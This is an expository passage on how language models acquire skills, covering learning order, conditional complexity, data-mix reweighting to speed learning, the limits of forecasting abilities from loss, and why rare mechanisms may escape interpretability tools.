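The original parity task has independent problems, so learning one doesn't help with another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) removes this limitation with a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. As before, control bits indicate which problem to solve. Each control bit has its own set of, say, three bits. If one control bit is on, the network has to find the parity of its set. If two are on, the network has to find the parity of all six bits in their two sets.

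Learning the six-bit problem from scratch would be very hard, because there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six bits out of 100, compared with about 160,000 ways to choose three. A network that has already learned both three-bit problems only has to combine their answers.

Minniti and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for learning time. Each training update moves the network toward a missing skill $q$ by an amount proportional to $p_q s_q$, where $p_q$ is the skill's use frequency and $s_q$ is the average progress from an example that needs it. If the network has to cover a distance $d_q$, the time required is

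$$T_q \propto \frac{d_q}{p_q s_q} = \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}.$$

They call $\kappa_q = d_q/s_q$ the conditional complexity because it depends on what the network has already learned. For example, a network that can already square numbers can learn $x^8$ much more easily, since it only has to square three times.

The formula implies that a network can learn a harder skill before a simpler one. Suppose the simpler skill has a complexity of 4, and the harder one has a complexity of 10 from scratch but only 2 once the network has learned the simpler one. If both are equally common, the network learns the simpler skill at time 4 and the harder one at time 6. If the harder skill is five times as common, learning it directly takes $10/5 = 2$ units of time, so the network learns it first.

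Minniti and colleagues saw this reversal in a two-level parity task. Networks learned the simpler problems first when questions about the harder problems were 1.1 times as common as questions about the simpler ones, but learned most of the harder problems first when questions about those were five times as common. A dependency between two skills therefore comes partly from the training data, and changing the mix of text could remove it.

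Even without dependencies, frequency didn't determine the exact order in which problems were learned. Across 64 parity problems of equal complexity, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80. In language, measuring $\kappa_q$ is the harder problem. Minniti and colleagues used a rough substitute for their transformer that writes numbers in words, based on how many parts of the network each unit involved, but they could calculate this substitute only after training.

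Learning order can also suggest dependencies that don't exist. Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, describe a domino effect, in which a network starts learning some skills just as it finishes others. This can happen because the later skill builds on the earlier one, or only because the earlier one is more common. If a model reliably learns to translate French just after it learns to form plurals, we can't conclude that it needs plurals to translate French.

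### Do different models learn in the same order?

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that large language models acquire skills in a stable, common order and learn the components of a skill before the skill itself.

The study used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", putting a word in capitals, or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that combined simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". It tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. A model counted as having learned a task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

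With a threshold of 80%, the 45 rank correlations between pairs of models' learning orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned copying first, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning near the end. The order was similar even for models trained on very different mixtures of text and code.

But the agreement depends heavily on the threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead dated each task by when a model reached 80% of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.50 and the lowest to 0.08. They argue that a relative threshold is misleading because a weak model can reach 80% of a very poor best score early. This objection is reasonable, but the fixed threshold has a problem too. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, so some of the agreement comes from models failing to learn the same tasks rather than from learning the others in the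 same order.

There is moderately good evidence that a composite task emerges no earlier than its components. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite task emerged before one of its components, and in three before both. If the order were random and there were no ties, we would expect about 25 cases of each kind. But there were probably many ties, because each model had so few checkpoints, and a tie counts in favor of the hypothesis.

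All three complete reversals involved giving the first letter of something. This may be because the simple version uses whole sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions use single words, which could make the supposed component harder than the operation the composite task needs.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task changed during training without measuring it at each checkpoint. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity on examples it answered correctly. They then predicted the task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar internal activity. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model, and were off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average.

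This method is useful for filling in a curve nobody measured, but it can't forecast one, because it needs examples that the model already answers correctly and the other tasks' accuracy from the same training run. The percentage of variation explained also overstates the method's accuracy, because it is a squared correlation, and any two curves that rise at about the same time are highly correlated. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error grew by about 13 percentage points. So even in this setting, knowing how a model learned the components wasn't enough to tell when it would learn to combine them.

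### Bringing the drops forward

If each token has a learning time, a developer could show a model more of the text it is about to learn. To test this, Wang and colleagues first trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated the learning times of a billion candidate tokens. They scored each training sample by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they resumed training at step 2,000, using high-scoring samples more often and low-scoring samples less often. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

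They had to choose whole samples because a model can't train on one token without processing the text before it. This weakens the effect, since a sample with many tokens the model is about to learn also contains many that it learned long ago or won't learn for a long time.

In a second version, Wang and colleagues kept adjusting the mix. They fitted a power law to each sample's loss, extrapolated it, and at each stage favored the samples whose loss they expected to fall most. They began adjusting the mix after 1,000 steps of a run on 5 billion tokens. The speedup settled at about 1.12 times, so the model reached a given loss in about 11% fewer steps. A developer has to gather each sample's loss curve first, but can reuse the curves for several runs.

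In both cases, the comparison was with the original mix, so we don't know whether a simpler rule, such as favoring samples whose loss is currently falling fastest, would have done as well. The second version doesn't use sigmoids or token learning times, so its success isn't specific evidence that tokens are learned suddenly.

The effect was much larger on synthetic arithmetic, where only the answer to each problem counts toward the loss, so every sample has a single learning time. Before changing the mix, Wang and colleagues tested which problems the model needed by resuming training for 10,000 steps with wrong answers on 5% of the problems. Wrong answers to problems that the model wouldn't learn within the original run made almost no difference. When the wrong answers were on problems it had learned early, the model forgot some of those problems, but the loss then kept falling at about the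 usual rate.

They therefore moved 10 percentage points of the training mix from problems learned early to problems whose learning times fell in one narrow range. There were 100 such ranges, so the chosen problems became roughly ten times as common.

| Training resumed at step | Most useful problems: original learning time (approximate steps) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 to 125,000 | 2.32 |
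| 200,000 | 200,000 to 240,000 | 3.42 |
| 300,000 | 280,000 to 360,000 | 5.58 |

The order in which problems were learned correlated at 0.87 between two training mixes. Problems much too easy or too hard for the model's current stage were of little use. The useful range widened later in training, probably because learning order is less predictable for problems learned late.

To find out where the speedup came from, Wang and colleagues compared the drops on the same problems with and without the extra examples. With the extra examples, the drops came earlier, but the loss fell at about the same peak rate, as we would expect if extra examples mainly shorten the plateau. The earlier drops are also good evidence that learning times can be changed, although the arithmetic task is far simpler than modeling text.

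Baherwani and colleagues brought an ability forward more directly. They took a Pythia checkpoint from just before the model could continue a repeated sequence, and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement without further training, so the rest of the network was evidently almost ready to use the right attention patterns.

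### Why abilities are harder to forecast than the loss

Suppose we estimate when a model will learn each of 10,000 skills, and each estimate is off by a factor of two, half of them too early and half too late. The errors largely cancel in the mean loss, but the estimate for any one skill is still off by a factor of two, and an ability that requires five skills won't appear until the model has learned all five.

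In practice we can't even make these estimates, because nobody knows the use frequencies of skills that models haven't learned. The clustering methods described earlier need a trained model, and Michaud and colleagues' version uses only tokens that the model already predicts confidently. Researchers could use a large model to estimate when a smaller one will learn a skill, but developers of the largest models have no larger model to use.

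Chance also limits prediction. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters could continue a repeated sequence of numbers, using ten seeds for each size. Larger models learned this earlier on average, but the training step at which they did so varied widely between seeds of the same size. All ten seeds learned it at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. So even a perfect theory of use frequencies might give only the probability that a single run will have the ability by a given step.

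Developers usually attempt the less ambitious task of predicting a benchmark score from the aggregate loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study of this approach. They called a task predictable if its scores, plotted against the loss, fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation such as an exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. Sudden improvements are especially hard to forecast because accuracy may be at chance in every smaller model.

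The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks and may not apply to others. Lourie and colleagues found that the same task could look predictable in one study and irregular in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another, possibly because the two studies used different numbers of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

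Even the choice of validation text mattered. When the researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on two different web collections followed the same trend on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, but one collection seemed clearly better when they measured loss on computer code. Two models can have the same mean loss on one text despite having learned different things, if those things lower its loss by the same amount.

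### A healthy scaling law can hide missing skills

In *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud considers a model that never learns every $M$th quantum, however large it gets. We might expect its scaling law to look wrong. But because the use frequencies follow a power law, the skipped quanta have a total frequency of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} p_{jM} = M^{-(\alpha+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} p_j = M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

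The loss on their tokens never falls, so the floor is higher by $(b-a)M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $b-a$ is the drop from learning one quantum. Once the model has passed rank $n$ on the list, the improvement still to come is

$$(b-a)\sum_{\substack{k>n\\ M\,\nmid\,k}} p_k \approx \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

This is the original power law multiplied by a constant, with the same exponent. Here is what happens when a model misses every tenth quantum, using the earlier example with $\alpha = 0.5$ and drops of 1 bit:

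| Rank reached | Complete model: loss above its floor | Model with gaps: loss above its own floor | Model with gaps: loss above the complete model's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.101 |
| 400 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.066 |
| 1,600 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.049 |

Each model's loss above its own floor halves with every fourfold increase in rank. The only lasting sign that a tenth of all skills are missing is a floor 0.03 bits too high. To notice this, we would need to know the right floor very precisely, but the two fits by Xu and colleagues put it at 0.23 and 2.3 nats for similar web text.

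Most of those 0.03 bits come from the few most common quanta that the model skips. If the model learned all of the first 1,000 quanta and missed every tenth one after that, the floor would rise by only 0.002 bits.

Some gaps in what a model learns would show up in its scaling curve. If the model missed a growing share of quanta as they got rarer, the exponent would change, and if it missed everything beyond some rank, the curve would flatten early. But the scaling plot could still be a straight line if the training text or architecture kept the model from learning certain skills, so a straight line doesn't show that a model is learning everything it should.

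### What interpretability tools might overlook

Michaud worries about interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside networks, because of the same arithmetic. A large model may have a great many mechanisms that it uses extremely rarely, and the usual tools could easily miss them.

Suppose a model uses some mechanism on one token in 100 million. A researcher who records the model's activity on 10 million tokens has about a 10% chance of seeing the mechanism at all. Seeing it once may not help much. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are trained to minimize the average error in reconstructing a network's activity, and leaving out something that occurs once in 10 million tokens barely affects that average. A tool could therefore reconstruct almost all of a model's activity and still miss a large share of its mechanisms.

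Michaud is hopeful, arguing that the mechanisms we most need to understand are probably used more often. That seems plausible for general abilities such as planning or keeping track of what other people believe, which are useful in many kinds of text. The argument is less reassuring for behavior that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. Researchers can compensate for the rarity by giving the model text that calls for a particular mechanism, but to choose that text they must already suspect that the mechanism exists.
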